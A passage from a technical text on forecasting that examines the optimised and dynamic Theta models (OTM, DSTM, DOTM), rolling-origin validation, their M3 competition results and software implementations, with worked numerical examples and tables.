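OTM is SES with drift in another notation. Its drift and starting level are

b = (1−1/θ)B_n and L_0 = ℓ_0 + (1−1/θ)A_n

To prove it, let D_{t−1} be everything that μ_t adds to ℓ_{t−1}. From the formula for μ_t, this quantity follows the rule D_t = (1−α)D_{t−1} + b. Now define a new level, L_t = ℓ_t + D_t − b. The one-step forecast becomes L_{t−1} + b, and substituting the two updating rules gives

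L_t = αY_t + (1−α)(L_{t−1} + b)

which is the updating rule for SES with drift. With θ = 2, the starting level in the example is 5.2 + 3.95 = 9.15 and the drift is 0.85, the values found earlier for the classical method. With θ = 5 they are 8.64 and 1.36.

### The limits on the drift

Since θ is at least 1, the trend weight lies between 0 and 1, so the drift lies between zero and the fitted slope. The drift is zero when θ = 1 and approaches the full slope as θ grows. SES with a freely estimated drift does not have this restriction.

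Solving the mapping for θ shows what lies outside the range:

θ = B_n/(B_n − b)

In the small series, B_n is 1.7. A drift of 2.5, steeper than the fitted line, would need θ = −2.1, and a drift of −0.5, in the opposite direction, would need θ = 0.77. OTM allows neither value of θ. If the fitted slope is zero, the drift in OTM is also zero, whatever the value of θ.

Every OTM can be rewritten as SES with drift, but an SES model with drift can be rewritten as an OTM only if its drift lies in the permitted range. For a given α, if the best free drift falls outside that range, OTM has to use the nearest limit, so the two models' forecasts differ even with a perfect search. Fiorucci and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the models as mathematically equivalent and expect perfect optimisers to produce the same forecasts from both, though they later acknowledge that the two parameter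 ranges do not match exactly.

The limits seem a sensible safeguard on short series because they prevent forecasts from falling when the fitted line rises, or from rising faster than the line. But they can make forecasts worse after a turning point. The earlier series 10, 14, 18, 16, 14 has a fitted slope of +1 despite its recent fall, so OTM could at best make its forecasts flat.

### Two procedures with the same name

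The name OTM covers two ways of choosing θ. In the 2015 preprint, where the M stands for "method", Fioruci and colleagues try a short list of values on held-back data. In the 2016 article, Fiorucci and colleagues estimate θ together with α and ℓ_0 by minimising the sum of squared one-step errors, Σ(Y_t − μ_t)². If the errors are normally distributed, these are also the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed data most probable.

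The team's R package, forecTheta, contains both. Its manual, *Forecasting Time Series by Theta Models* (Fiorucci, Louzada and Faluhelyi, 2026), assigns otm() to the 2016 article and otm.arxiv() to the preprint. Results from one function are weak evidence of the other's accuracy. By default, otm() searches for α between 0.1 and 0.99 and for θ between 1 and ten billion, starting from α = 0.5, θ = 2 and ℓ_0 = Y_1/2. This ℓ_0 amounts to starting SES on Z(2) at the first observation.

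The search is hard because changing θ alters both the drift and the starting level. If the program changes θ from 2 to 3 in the small series and leaves ℓ_0 at 5.2, the drift rises from 0.85 to 1.13, but the starting level L_0 also rises from 9.15 to 10.47. The program has to adjust ℓ_0 at the same time to cancel the rise in L_0. In SES with drift, the drift and the starting level are separate parameters. This difference is one reason imperfect optimisers give different answers for the two models.

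Least squares also has a more basic weakness as a way of choosing the trend weight. OTM uses the same A_n and B_n for every period and estimates both from the whole series, so the "forecast" of period 2 relies on a line fitted to data that include period 20. This tends to make the trend look more useful than it would have been if fitted only to the data available at the time.

In the small series with α = 0.5, the best free drift is 1.708, just above the fitted slope, so OTM sets θ to the highest value the program allows. Lowering α to 0.1, the minimum that otm() accepts, reduces the sum of squared errors from 8.23 to 5.64, with θ again at its maximum. The forecast for period 6 is then 18.11, almost on the fitted line. Five observations are too few for fitting three parameters, but yearly series often have not many more than a dozen.

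The same is true of longer series that follow a random walk. When α = 1, the drift that minimises the squared errors is the average change. If the series has no true drift, the best share of the fitted slope to keep is zero, as the shrinkage formula showed. Yet for a given fitted slope, the expected average change is about five sixths of that slope. Without the limits on θ, least squares would therefore keep most of a trend that arose by chance, because it chooses the drift that best fits the past without allowing for the noise in that estimate. This may partly explain why the 2016 version of OTM did slightly worse than the classical method on M3 by sMAPE, though slightly better by MASE.

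Packages that choose among Theta models by their fit have the same problem. Durbyn's *Theta Method (STM, OTM, DSTM, DOTM)*, the documentation of a Julia package, describes an automatic mode that selects the version with the lowest in-sample mean squared error. The standard model with θ = 2 is a special case of OTM, so with a perfect search and the same error measure, its in-sample error can never be lower than OTM's, even on series where it would forecast better. The package also lets the user minimise errors up to 30 steps ahead instead of one. This makes the fitting more like the forecasting task, but OTM's trend line still comes from the full series.

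### Choosing θ by rolling validation

In the preprint, Fioruci and colleagues compare values of θ by their forecasts of data that were not used to fit the lines, a procedure they call generalised rolling origin evaluation. An origin is the last period of a training sample. Four numbers define the scheme: the first origin n_1, the number of periods m by which the origin moves, the number of periods H forecast from each origin, and the number of origins p.

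The steps are as follows.

1. Test the series for seasonality and adjust it if necessary.
2. Take the observations up to the first origin. Fit the straight line and, for each candidate θ, forecast the next H periods.
3. Compare those forecasts with the actual values and record the errors.
4. Move the origin forward by m periods, refit everything on the longer training sample and repeat, until there have been p origins.
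5. Add up the errors for each θ and keep the value with the smallest total.
6. Refit the two lines on the whole series with that θ, forecast the future and restore any seasonality.

In symbols, the total for each θ is

l(θ) = Σ_i Σ_j g(Y_{n_i+j}, F_{n_i+j})

where i runs over the origins n_1, n_2, …, n_p, and j runs from 1 to H or to the end of the data, whichever comes first. The function g can be the squared error, the absolute error or the symmetric percentage error that sMAPE averages.

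For example, the preprint describes a series of 64 observations with a first origin of 25 and m = H = 13. The next origins are 38 and 51, and the forecasts cover periods 26 to 38, 39 to 51 and 52 to 64, so three fits are enough to test the method on 39 observations. A single split of the same series, with 44 observations for training and 20 for validation, would be quicker, but the result would depend more on the particular period used for validation.

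To illustrate the arithmetic, we forecast the small series one period ahead from origins 3 and 4, with α fixed at 0.5. The actual values are 15 in period 4 and 17 in period 5.

| θ | Forecast of period 4 | Forecast of period 5 | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 13.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 11.44 | 14.31 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 11.58 | 14.75 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 11.70 | 15.10 | 5.20 |

The trend line differs between origins, with a slope of 0.5 after three observations and 1.4 after four. Both actual values lie above all the forecasts, so validation selects the largest θ on the list, and the final forecast for period 6 is 17.64. One low value in period 5 could have reversed the choice. Validation avoids the look-ahead in the trend line, but its comparison of θ values is noisy when the held-back sample is small.

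The candidate values of θ in the preprint run from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The team had tried a standard numerical optimiser but found it slow, and they argued that small changes in θ hardly alter the theta line. The resulting trend weights are unevenly spaced. The first two are 0 and 0.33, which leaves no option for a series that needs only a little trend, while the last three are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80.

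They stop at 5 because, they argue, theta lines with a large θ vary so much that they become unpredictable. The lines do vary that much, but the forecast gives them a weight of only 1/θ, and the one-step forecast in the example rises only from 17.64 at θ = 5 to 18.29 at infinity. In practice, the cap limits the drift to 80% of the fitted slope. This mild shrinkage might help on noisy series, but it would leave out a fifth of the trend on series like the telephone data, where the trend was strong and steady.

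Seasonal adjustment comes before validation, so the seasonal indices are estimated from data that include the held-back values. This makes the validation errors somewhat smaller than real forecast errors. Because the indices are the same for every θ, this probably has little effect on which θ is chosen.

*GROEC* (Fiorucci and Louzada, 2020) also uses the validation scheme to combine forecasts from Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, giving more weight to those with smaller validation errors. The combination placed fifth in the M4 competition.

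### The 2015 test on the M3 series

Fioruci and colleagues ran eight validation schemes on the 3,003 M3 series. In every scheme, H equals h, the number of periods to be forecast in the competition. The table gives the results with the symmetric percentage error as the loss. The "errors compared" figures are for one monthly series, where h is 18, and follow from each scheme's definition. The times are for all 3,003 series.

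| Scheme | First origin | Origin moves by | Origins | Errors compared | sMAPE (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | n−h | no move | 1 | 18 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
| (b) | n−h | h/2 | 2 | 27 | 12.90 | 2.66 |
| (c) | n−h | h/3 | 3 | 36 | 12.88 | 4.26 |
| (d) | n−h | 1 | h | 171 | 12.85 | 15.99 |
| (e) | n−2h | h | 2 | 36 | 12.95 | 2.63 |
| (f) | n−2h | h/2 | 4 | 63 | 12.93 | 5.01 |
| (g) | n−2h | h/3 | 6 | 90 | 12.95 | 8.05 |
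| (h) | n−2h | 1 | h | 324 | 13.07 | 15.22 |
| Classical Theta | – | – | – | – | 13.09 | 0.20 |

All eight schemes beat the classical method, by between 0.02 and 0.24 percentage points. Scheme (h) uses the most validation errors but gave the worst result. It starts early, moves one period at a time and stops after h origins, so for a monthly series its last training sample ends 19 months before the end of the data. The other schemes continue to more recent origins, so scheme (h) may choose a θ that suited an earlier part of the series.

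Starting at n−2h also leaves short series with very little training data. For 192 yearly and 52 quarterly series, the first training sample would have had fewer than four observations, so the team used four. Even so, the early start gave a lower sMAPE on yearly data.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Theta | 16.73 | 9.30 | 13.88 | 4.92 |
| OTM, scheme (d) | 16.21 | 9.14 | 13.66 | 4.66 |
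| OTM, scheme (f) | 15.96 | 9.37 | 13.76 | 4.58 |
| OTM, scheme (h) | 16.11 | 9.41 | 13.93 | 4.65 |

The largest gain, 0.77 points, was on the yearly series with scheme (f). The same scheme was slightly worse than the classical method on quarterly data, and scheme (h) was worse on both quarterly and monthly data. In the "other" group, OTM improved on classical Theta but remained behind the damped trend, at 4.26%.

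The loss function mattered less than the scheme. With absolute errors, the overall sMAPE ranged from 12.86% to 13.07%. With squared errors, scheme (d) again reached 12.85%. That figure is the best of 24 combinations, all scored on the same test data, so it probably overstates the gain a new user should expect. Scheme (a), the simplest, needed no tuning of the origins and scored between 12.96% and 13.02% depending on the loss function, an improvement of roughly 0.1 points.

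The team also compared ranks with a test called multiple comparisons with the best. For each series, the test ranks the methods from most to least accurate, then puts an interval around each method's average rank. Two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap. When accuracy was measured by the symmetric percentage error, every OTM scheme ranked significantly better than classical Theta at the 5% level, including scheme (h), whose average error was almost the same as Theta's. Scheme (c) had the best average rank, and (a), (b) and (d) did not differ significantly from it.

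A method with a better rank wins more often, but not necessarily by much. The test also compares one classical method with eight close relatives. On many series, all eight probably rank above it or all rank below it, which would make its rank more variable than the test assumes. The evidence for a small improvement is reasonable, but the significance level should not be taken too literally.

Scheme (c), the default in otm.arxiv(), looks like the best compromise. It came within 0.03 points of scheme (d) in about a quarter of the time, taking 4.26 minutes for all 3,003 series on the team's server. Automatic ARIMA selection took 5.74 minutes and automatic exponential smoothing took 13.10. In the preprint's trials of other methods for forecasting Z(θ), Holt's method was always worse than SES. The damped trend generally helped in the "other" group but greatly increased computing time.

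## The dynamic optimised Theta model: re-estimating the trend at every period

OTM chooses θ using one-step errors that depend on a line fitted to the whole series, including data from after the period being forecast. For the small series, it uses the whole-series slope of 1.7 in every period, although a line fitted only to the data through period 2 has a slope of 2.0, and one fitted through period 3 has a slope of 0.5.

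The dynamic optimised Theta model (DOTM) removes this flaw by refitting the line each period to the data seen so far. Fiorucci and colleagues introduced it together with the 2016 version of OTM. Its forecast of period t+1 is the one OTM would give, with the same α, θ and ℓ_0, if the series had ended at period t. A simpler version, the dynamic standard Theta model (DSTM), also refits the line each period but keeps θ at 2.

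### The recursions

The forecast and level equations are those of OTM, except that A_{t−1} and B_{t−1} replace A_n and B_n:

μ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + (1−1/θ)[(1−α)^{t−1}A_{t−1} + ((1−(1−α)^t)/α)B_{t−1}]

ℓ_t = αY_t + (1−α)ℓ_{t−1}

Three more equations update the running mean Ȳ_t, the slope and the intercept:

Ȳ_t = [(t−1)Ȳ_{t−1} + Y_t]/t

B_t = [(t−2)B_{t−1} + 6(Y_t − Ȳ_{t−1})/t]/(t+1)

A_t = Ȳ_t − B_t(t+1)/2

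All the starting values A_0, B_0, B_1 and Ȳ_0 are zero.

The slope equation is ordinary least squares, rearranged so that the program doesn't have to reprocess old data. When observation t arrives, the numerator of the slope formula, Σ(t − t̄)(Y_t − Ȳ), grows by (t−1)(Y_t − Ȳ_{t−1})/2, and the denominator becomes t(t²−1)/12. Dividing the new numerator by the new denominator gives the equation for B_t.

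Another arrangement shows more clearly what a new observation does:

B_t = B_{t−1} + [6/(t(t+1))] × [Y_t − (A_{t−1} + B_{t−1}t)]

The last bracket is the signed distance of the new value from the extended line, so the slope rises if the value is above the line and falls if it is below. The multiplier in front of the bracket shrinks from 0.2 at period 5 to 0.016 at period 19 and 0.0004 at period 115.

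The name "dynamic" is slightly misleading, because the slope in DOTM is always fitted to the whole history and barely moves after a hundred observations. Holt's method gives recent changes in the level a fixed weight, so its slope can follow a turn in the data however long the series is. For the earlier series 10, 14, 18, 16, 14, the refitted DOTM slope is 4 after two observations, 4 after three, 2.2 after four and 1.0 after five, so it is still positive after two falls.

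### The example, period by period

The table shows the recursions applied to the small series with θ = 2, α = 0.5 and ℓ_0 = 5.2, the values used earlier for OTM. The mean, slope, intercept and level in each row include that period's observation. The forecasts in the last two columns were made one period earlier.

| Period | Data | Mean so far | Slope B_t | Intercept A_t | Level ℓ_t | Dynamic forecast | Static forecast |
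|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 7.60 | 5.20 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.80 | 10.10 | 10.85 |
| 3 | 11 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.40 | 12.55 | 12.28 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 12.70 | 11.49 | 12.49 |
| 5 | 17 | 13.0 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 14.85 | 14.32 | 14.59 |

For period 4, for example, the program starts from the level of 10.4 and adds half of 0.125×10.0 + 1.875×0.5, which gives 11.49. The static model reaches 12.49 because its line already reflects the high values in periods 4 and 5.

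The static forecast is closer to the data in all five periods, but both models forecast 16.65 for period 6 because they have the same level and the same fitted line at the end of the data. The closer fit therefore does not show that the static model forecasts better. With equal parameters, the two models' forecasts can differ only for past periods and for horizons beyond the next period.

The dynamic forecast for period 1 is ℓ_0, since there is no line yet, and for period 2 the slope is still zero. Fiorucci and colleagues therefore suggest starting the sum of squared errors for the dynamic models at period 3, the first period with two earlier points to fit a line through. The program searches for the α, θ and ℓ_0 that minimise this sum.

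Those three parameters still come from the whole series, as do the seasonal indices. Only the trend line is free of later data.

### What refitting does to the estimate of θ

A random walk without drift shows the benefit. With α = 1, the dynamic one-step error is

(Y_t − Y_{t−1}) − (1−1/θ)B_{t−1}

The slope B_{t−1} depends only on earlier changes, which in a random walk are independent of the new one. The product of the slope and the new change therefore averages zero, so least squares does not systematically give the trend a positive weight. In OTM, the slope B_n is calculated from the same changes it is used to predict, so least squares without the limits on θ would keep about five sixths of a slope that arose by chance.

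Refitting has a cost when the drift is real. Many of the slopes used in the fit rest on only a few observations, so they are much noisier than the slope that goes into the final forecast. For a random walk with drift μ, the weight that minimises the expected sum of squared errors is

μ²/(μ² + V̄)

where V̄ is the average variance of all the slopes used along the way. The best share for the final forecast has the same form, with the variance of the last slope instead. If the shocks are five times the drift, the weight that fits the past best is about 0.16 with 19 observations, while the best share for the forecast is 0.39. With 115 observations, the two figures are 0.44 and 0.79.

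So DOTM replaces a bias towards the trend with a bias against it, although individual estimates vary widely around these averages. The second bias is small for series with a strong, steady trend. For example, if the shocks are only as large as the drift, the weight is 0.83 with 19 observations. The M3 data are needed to determine which bias reduces accuracy more on real series.

### Forecasting more than one period ahead

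Beyond the next period, the model has no new data, so it updates its line with its own forecasts. The program treats the forecast for period n+1 as an observation, updates the mean, slope, intercept and level, and calculates the forecast for period n+2. It repeats this up to the last horizon.

In the example, the first forecast is 16.65, which is 1.45 below the extended line at 18.1. Feeding this forecast back into the model lowers the slope by a seventh of that distance, from 1.70 to 1.49. The level becomes 15.75 and the intercept 8.38, so the second forecast is 17.29, compared with 17.50 from the static model.

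| Period | Slope used | Dynamic forecast | Static forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.70 | 16.65 | 16.65 |
| 7 | 1.49 | 17.29 | 17.50 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 17.88 | 18.35 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 18.41 | 19.20 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 18.91 | 20.05 |

The dynamic path flattens, much as a damped trend does, although the model has no damping parameter. With half weight on the trend, the forecasts rise more slowly than the line, so each one lowers the next fitted line a little. The path can also bend upwards. If the series ends far above its fitted line, the first forecasts also lie above it, and re-estimating the trend with them makes the slope steeper.

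How far the flattening goes depends on θ. At long horizons the forecasts rise by about (1−1/θ)B_t per period. A least-squares line through a curve of the form t^p has a slope of 6/((p+1)(p+2)) times the curve's own slope at its end, so the two agree when

(p+1)(p+2) = 6(1−1/θ)

At θ = 2 this gives p = 0.30, so the forecasts keep rising but ever more slowly. Below θ = 1.5, p is negative and the forecasts level off. For very large θ, p approaches 1 and the path stays close to a straight line.

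The bend in the dynamic forecasts matters less in practice than in the small series, because forecasters rarely forecast as far ahead as the length of their data. For a perfectly straight series of 19 observations, with θ = 2 and α = 1, the static forecasts rise by 3 times the slope over the next six periods, and the dynamic forecasts by 2.91 times. Any large difference in accuracy between the static and dynamic models on typical M3 series probably comes from the parameter estimates rather than the bend.

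### The 2016 test on the M3 series

Fiorucci and colleagues tested the models on all 3,003 M3 series, using the original competition's forecast horizons. They removed seasonality by classical decomposition, estimated parameters by least squares and scored the forecasts by sMAPE and MASE.

Their comparison included the classical method, two versions of SES with drift (one using half the fitted slope, the other a freely estimated drift), and five benchmarks: the naive forecast, SES, the damped trend, and two automatic procedures from the R package forecast. One procedure chooses among exponential smoothing models (ETS) and the other among ARIMA models, both using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Holt's undamped method was not among the benchmarks.

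The researchers ran each benchmark on both the original and the seasonally adjusted data. The tables show the adjusted runs, so every method is compared on the same basis. The first table gives the sMAPE in per cent.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.88 | 10.02 | 16.76 | 6.30 | 15.38 |
| SES | 17.78 | 9.77 | 14.17 | 6.30 | 13.53 |
| Damped trend | 17.07 | 9.79 | 13.96 | 4.30 | 13.24 |
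| Automatic ETS | 16.89 | 9.80 | 14.04 | 4.34 | 13.28 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 17.62 | 9.74 | 15.68 | 4.54 | 14.49 |
| Classical Theta | 16.74 | 9.23 | 13.83 | 4.93 | 13.05 |
| SES with free drift | 17.19 | 9.40 | 15.06 | 5.00 | 13.98 |
| OTM | 16.60 | 9.14 | 14.11 | 4.85 | 13.21 |
| DSTM | 16.69 | 9.24 | 13.82 | 4.92 | 13.04 |
| DOTM | 15.94 | 9.28 | 13.74 | 4.58 | 12.90 |

The second gives the MASE.

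| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.17 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 3.09 | 1.37 |
| SES | 3.17 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 3.10 | 1.29 |
| Damped trend | 2.92 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Automatic ETS | 2.83 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.99 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.19 |
| Classical Theta | 2.77 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 2.28 | 1.16 |
| SES with free drift | 2.69 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 2.07 | 1.14 |
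| OTM | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 2.23 | 1.14 |
| DSTM | 2.76 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 2.27 | 1.16 |
| DOTM | 2.59 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 1.94 | 1.12 |

On the original data, the naive forecast, SES and the damped trend did much worse, with overall sMAPEs between 15.02% and 16.58%, because the versions used cannot model seasonality. Automatic ETS had the same sMAPE of 13.28% and a slightly better MASE of 1.15, and automatic ARIMA's sMAPE improved to 14.27%.

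DOTM has the best overall score on both measures, beating the classical method by 0.15 points (about 1%) on sMAPE and by 3% on MASE. These gains are small, but the sMAPE gain is larger than the 0.03-point spread among the equivalent versions of the classical method in the same study. The gains come mostly from short series. Yearly series make up only 10% of the forecasts in the overall sMAPE but account for about 55% of its net improvement.

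The quarterly series are an exception. DOTM's sMAPE there is 9.28%, against 9.23% for classical Theta, and its median percentage error is 4.45%, against 4.41%. The two methods have the same MASE to two decimals. The paper's results section acknowledges that DOTM did not improve on the classical method at this frequency, but its conclusion claims improvements "for all frequencies and error measures considered", which the tables do not support.

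DOTM was also less accurate than the damped trend, ETS and ARIMA on the "other" series, on both measures. Its lead over the best benchmark depends on the measure. On the original data, DOTM and ETS were practically tied on the overall median of the symmetric percentage errors, at 6.11% and 6.12%.

A rank test of the kind used in the 2015 study compared DOTM with the classical method, DSTM, OTM and SES with free drift. At the 10% significance level, DOTM ranked significantly better than each of the other four, which did not differ significantly from one another. The test left out ETS and the damped trend, so it does not show whether DOTM's lead over those benchmarks is significant.

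DOTM took 13.59 minutes to fit and forecast all the series, or roughly a quarter of a second each. The classical method took 7.37 minutes, and the automatic ARIMA and ETS procedures took 21.40 and 32.87 minutes on the adjusted data. Fiorucci and colleagues include a script in the forecTheta manual that reruns DOTM on the M3 series, so other researchers can check the figures.

DOTM later became a component of other methods, such as the M4 entry described in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020), which took the median of the forecasts from DOTM and three other models. However, DOTM updates only the trend, not the seasonal indices, and in the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) both it and the classical method failed when the seasonal pattern changed over time.

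### Why sMAPE and MASE disagree about OTM

OTM has a worse sMAPE than the classical method (13.21% against 13.05%) but a better MASE (1.14 against 1.16). SES with free drift also has a MASE of 1.14, but its sMAPE is worse still, at 13.98%.

The disagreement comes entirely from the monthly series. On yearly, quarterly and "other" data, OTM beats the classical method on both measures. On monthly data the two have the same MASE, but OTM's sMAPE is 0.28 points higher, and monthly series dominate the overall score.

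Fiorucci and colleagues attribute this to sMAPE's heavy penalty on forecasts that are far too low. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 10 scores 164%, and any forecast of zero or below scores the maximum of 200%. A forecast of 190 misses by as much as the forecast of 10 but scores only 62%, whereas MASE would score the two equally.

A model that can project the full fitted slope will occasionally extend a decline too far, and over 18 months even a moderate monthly drift adds up. The classical method extends only half of the slope, which limits the error. SES with free drift has no such limit, since its drift may be steeper than the fitted line.

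Medians and trimmed averages support this explanation. The median percentage error over all forecasts was 6.30% for the classical method, 6.23% for OTM and 6.21% for SES with free drift, which is the same ranking as on MASE. The researchers also recalculated sMAPE without the 10% of series with the highest errors and the 10% with the lowest. On monthly data, this reduced the gap between SES with free drift and OTM from 0.95 points to 0.23.

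OTM's high sMAPE still matters to users. A forecast near zero for a product that goes on selling 100 units a month is a real failure, and a firm that forecasts thousands of products automatically will encounter such cases. OTM is slightly better than the classical method on a typical series but riskier on a few. DOTM improved the typical result without raising the sMAPE, which was 13.74% on monthly series, compared with 13.83% for the classical method.

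### Where the gain comes from

DSTM and DOTM both refit the line at every period. They differ only in that DSTM fixes θ while DOTM estimates it, so comparing them isolates the effect of estimating θ. Fiorucci and colleagues calculated how much MASE fell from DSTM to DOTM, separately for series in which the automatic ETS procedure found a trend and those in which it did not. Negative figures mean that DOTM did worse.

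| Frequency | All series | With a trend | Without a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6.42% | 10.21% | −0.64% |
| Quarterly | 0.22% | 1.83% | −1.81% |
| Monthly | 1.38% | 3.63% | −0.77% |
| Other | 14.44% | 19.85% | 3.58% |

Nearly all of the gain is on trended series, especially the yearly and "other" ones. That fits the telephone data, where half the slope was far too little for a strong and steady trend. The same shortfall would also explain why the "other" group improved most, since the classical method had been weakest there relative to the benchmarks.

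The last column is more surprising, because DOTM did slightly worse on series with no trend at three of the four frequencies. For such series, θ should go to 1, which should improve the forecasts by removing the accidental half slope. One likely reason is that the fitted slope is already small, so removing it gains little, while the extra parameter adds estimation error.

The results are similar when the series are split by their estimated θ. In the 58% of series where θ was at most 2, DOTM's MASE was 0.12% worse than DSTM's. It was 7.57% better in the 42% with θ above 2, and 9.94% better in the 31% with θ above 3. The gain between 2 and 3 must therefore have been small, perhaps around 1%. Since θ is known before the forecasts are made, a user can use it to choose between the models. A fitted θ of 2 or less suggests that the simpler DSTM would do as well.

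The series that benefited from DOTM were those that needed more of their long-term trend, as the split by trend also indicates. The second line's weight of 1/θ cancels its exaggerated bends, so a high θ leaves the forecast with a larger weight on the trend, above two thirds when θ exceeds 3. The researchers interpret the result differently, writing that DOTM works well when high theta values are needed to capture the short-term behaviour of the series.

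In the tables, refitting with θ fixed at 2 lowers the overall sMAPE from 13.06% for the static standard model to 13.04% for DSTM and leaves the MASE at 1.16. With θ estimated, refitting lowers the sMAPE from 13.21% to 12.90% and the MASE from 1.14 to 1.12. So refitting helps almost only by improving the choice of parameters, as one would expect given that the first forecasts are identical and the bend is slight.

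Fiorucci and colleagues also tested this by dividing the series into two equal groups according to the percentage difference between OTM's and DOTM's estimates of θ. DOTM's MASE was 0.39% lower than OTM's where the estimates were close and 3.44% lower where they were far apart. Grouping by the trend weight would have been a sharper test, because large values of θ all give almost the same forecasts.

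If a better θ is the main benefit, a static model with a well-chosen θ should do about as well as DOTM. The 2015 results of Fioruci and colleagues suggest this, since validation with a static line lowered the sMAPE to between 12.85% and 13.07%, depending on the scheme. DOTM gets a similar result without a validation scheme because its one-step errors already work like a rolling validation of the trend line.

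### Automatic choice among the four models

Some packages now fit the standard model (STM), OTM, DSTM and DOTM to each series and keep the one with the lowest mean squared error. The choice depends on how the program measures the error.

The AutoTheta function in StatsForecast seems to select a model without cross-validation or held-back data, although Nixtla's tutorial *AutoTheta Model* says it uses one or the other. In Nixtla's reference page *Models*, AutoTheta has no setting for the length or number of test windows, whereas AutoMFLES, the next function on the page, has both. The tutorial's printed output also points to an in-sample score, because the "mse" of 100.578 for US candy production is exactly the value that the parameter search minimised. Recalculating it shows that it is the sum of squared one-step errors from the fourth observation onwards, divided by the average of the series,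 rather than a mean. The tutorial's example doesn't demonstrate the selection, because the code requests the standard model.

An in-sample score has two biases here. The first favours the optimised models, because DSTM is a special case of DOTM, and STM of OTM, and the score does not offset their closer fit with a penalty for the extra parameter. The choice is therefore in effect between OTM and DOTM.

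Between those two, the static model has an unfair advantage, because its trend line is fitted to the whole series, including periods later than the one being forecast. In the worked example, the squared errors for periods 4 and 5 add up to 12.1 for the static model and 19.5 for the dynamic one. A program would therefore choose the static model, although both give the same forecast for period 6. On real series the parameters would differ, but OTM would still have this advantage, so the rule may often reject DOTM, the model that forecast best in the M3 test.

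The Julia version of Durbyn also selects models by in-sample error. According to its documentation, it counts errors from period 3 for the dynamic models, so the four scores may not cover the same periods. The Python version, according to Durbyn's *Theta*, averages squared errors up to three steps ahead by default, but this does not remove the look-ahead in the static line.

The Julia guide recommends DSTM for changing trends and DOTM for longer series. The slope formula gives little support for choosing DSTM when the trend changes, because the refitted slope hardly changes once a series is long. The advice to use DOTM for longer series goes against the M3 results, where DOTM gained much more on yearly series, with a median of 19 observations, than on the longer monthly ones.

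The forecTheta package has a separate function for each model, and the user chooses between them. Its groe() function, described in the manual by Fiorucci and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison. It accepts any of the models and adds up its errors on later data from several origins. Refitting at each origin removes OTM's look-ahead, so both models forecast with a line fitted only to earlier observations.

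## Versions with more theta lines, curved trends or several series

OTM and DOTM adjust the weight of one straight trend line and keep the rest of the classical routine. Researchers have also changed the other choices that Petropoulos calls ad hoc, and some have extended the method to several series at once.

### A third theta line

Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos added a third line, Z(x), to Z(0) and Z(2) on the 1,428 monthly M3 series. For each series they held back 12 observations, tried each whole number from −1 to 3 as x, and kept the value that gave the most accurate forecasts of those observations. They repeated this with five sets of weights. The middle column of the table is the weighted average of the three theta coefficients, which must equal 1 for the lines to rebuild the data.

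| Weights on Z(0), Z(2) and Z(x) | Combined coefficient, from x = −1 to x = 3 | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, none (classical) | 1 | 13.85 |
| 33.3% each | 0.33 to 1.67 | 14.34 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.80 to 1.20 | 13.71 |
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 13.70 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.40 to 1.20 | 13.74 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.70 to 1.10 | 13.68 |

A small weight on the third line helped a little, and equal weights did clear harm. The algebra of theta lines suggests why. Let w be the weight on the straight line and c the combined coefficient, and suppose SES forecasts all the other lines with the same α and matching starting levels. The forecast is then

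F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + w[A_n + B_n(n+h) − s_n] + (c−1)(ℓ_n − s_n)

The first two terms are SES with a drift of w times the fitted slope. The last term appears only when the weighted theta lines do not add up to the original series. It shifts every forecast by (c − 1) times the smoothed difference between the series and its fitted line.

For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17 with α = 1, equal weights and x = 3, the shift is two thirds of the last residual, or 0.4. It can be much larger on longer series. The last value of a random walk typically lies about √(2n/15) shocks from its fitted line, which is roughly four shocks for 115 observations. A combined coefficient of 1.67 would then start the forecasts 2.6 shocks too far out, which is more than the unavoidable one-month-ahead error. A coefficient of 1.1 would shift them by only 0.4 shocks.

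A small shift towards the fitted line can help if the latest departure from it is temporary. This may explain why validation selected x = −1, the mirror image of the data, for almost 24% of the series, a result that surprised Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos. The most common choice was x = 3. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, x = 3 gives a combined coefficient of 1.1 and x = −1 gives 0.7. The third line therefore mostly moves the starting level away from the fitted line or towards it, which a forecaster could do directly without a third line.

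Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos then combined the best setting of each adjustment they had tried, including the shrunken seasonal indices and the changes to α described earlier. This reduced the sMAPE on the monthly M3 series from 13.85% to 13.57%. They had picked the settings on the same series, so the test on a larger collection of over 20,000 series from earlier competitions, textbooks and public databases is more useful.

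| Frequency | Classical Theta, sMAPE (%) | Modified version, sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 22.20 | 22.84 |
| Quarterly | 13.93 | 15.55 |
| Monthly | 6.30 | 6.12 |
| Weekly | 10.87 | 11.24 |
| Daily | 19.76 | 19.53 |
| Other | 5.91 | 6.00 |
| All | 9.64 | 9.77 |

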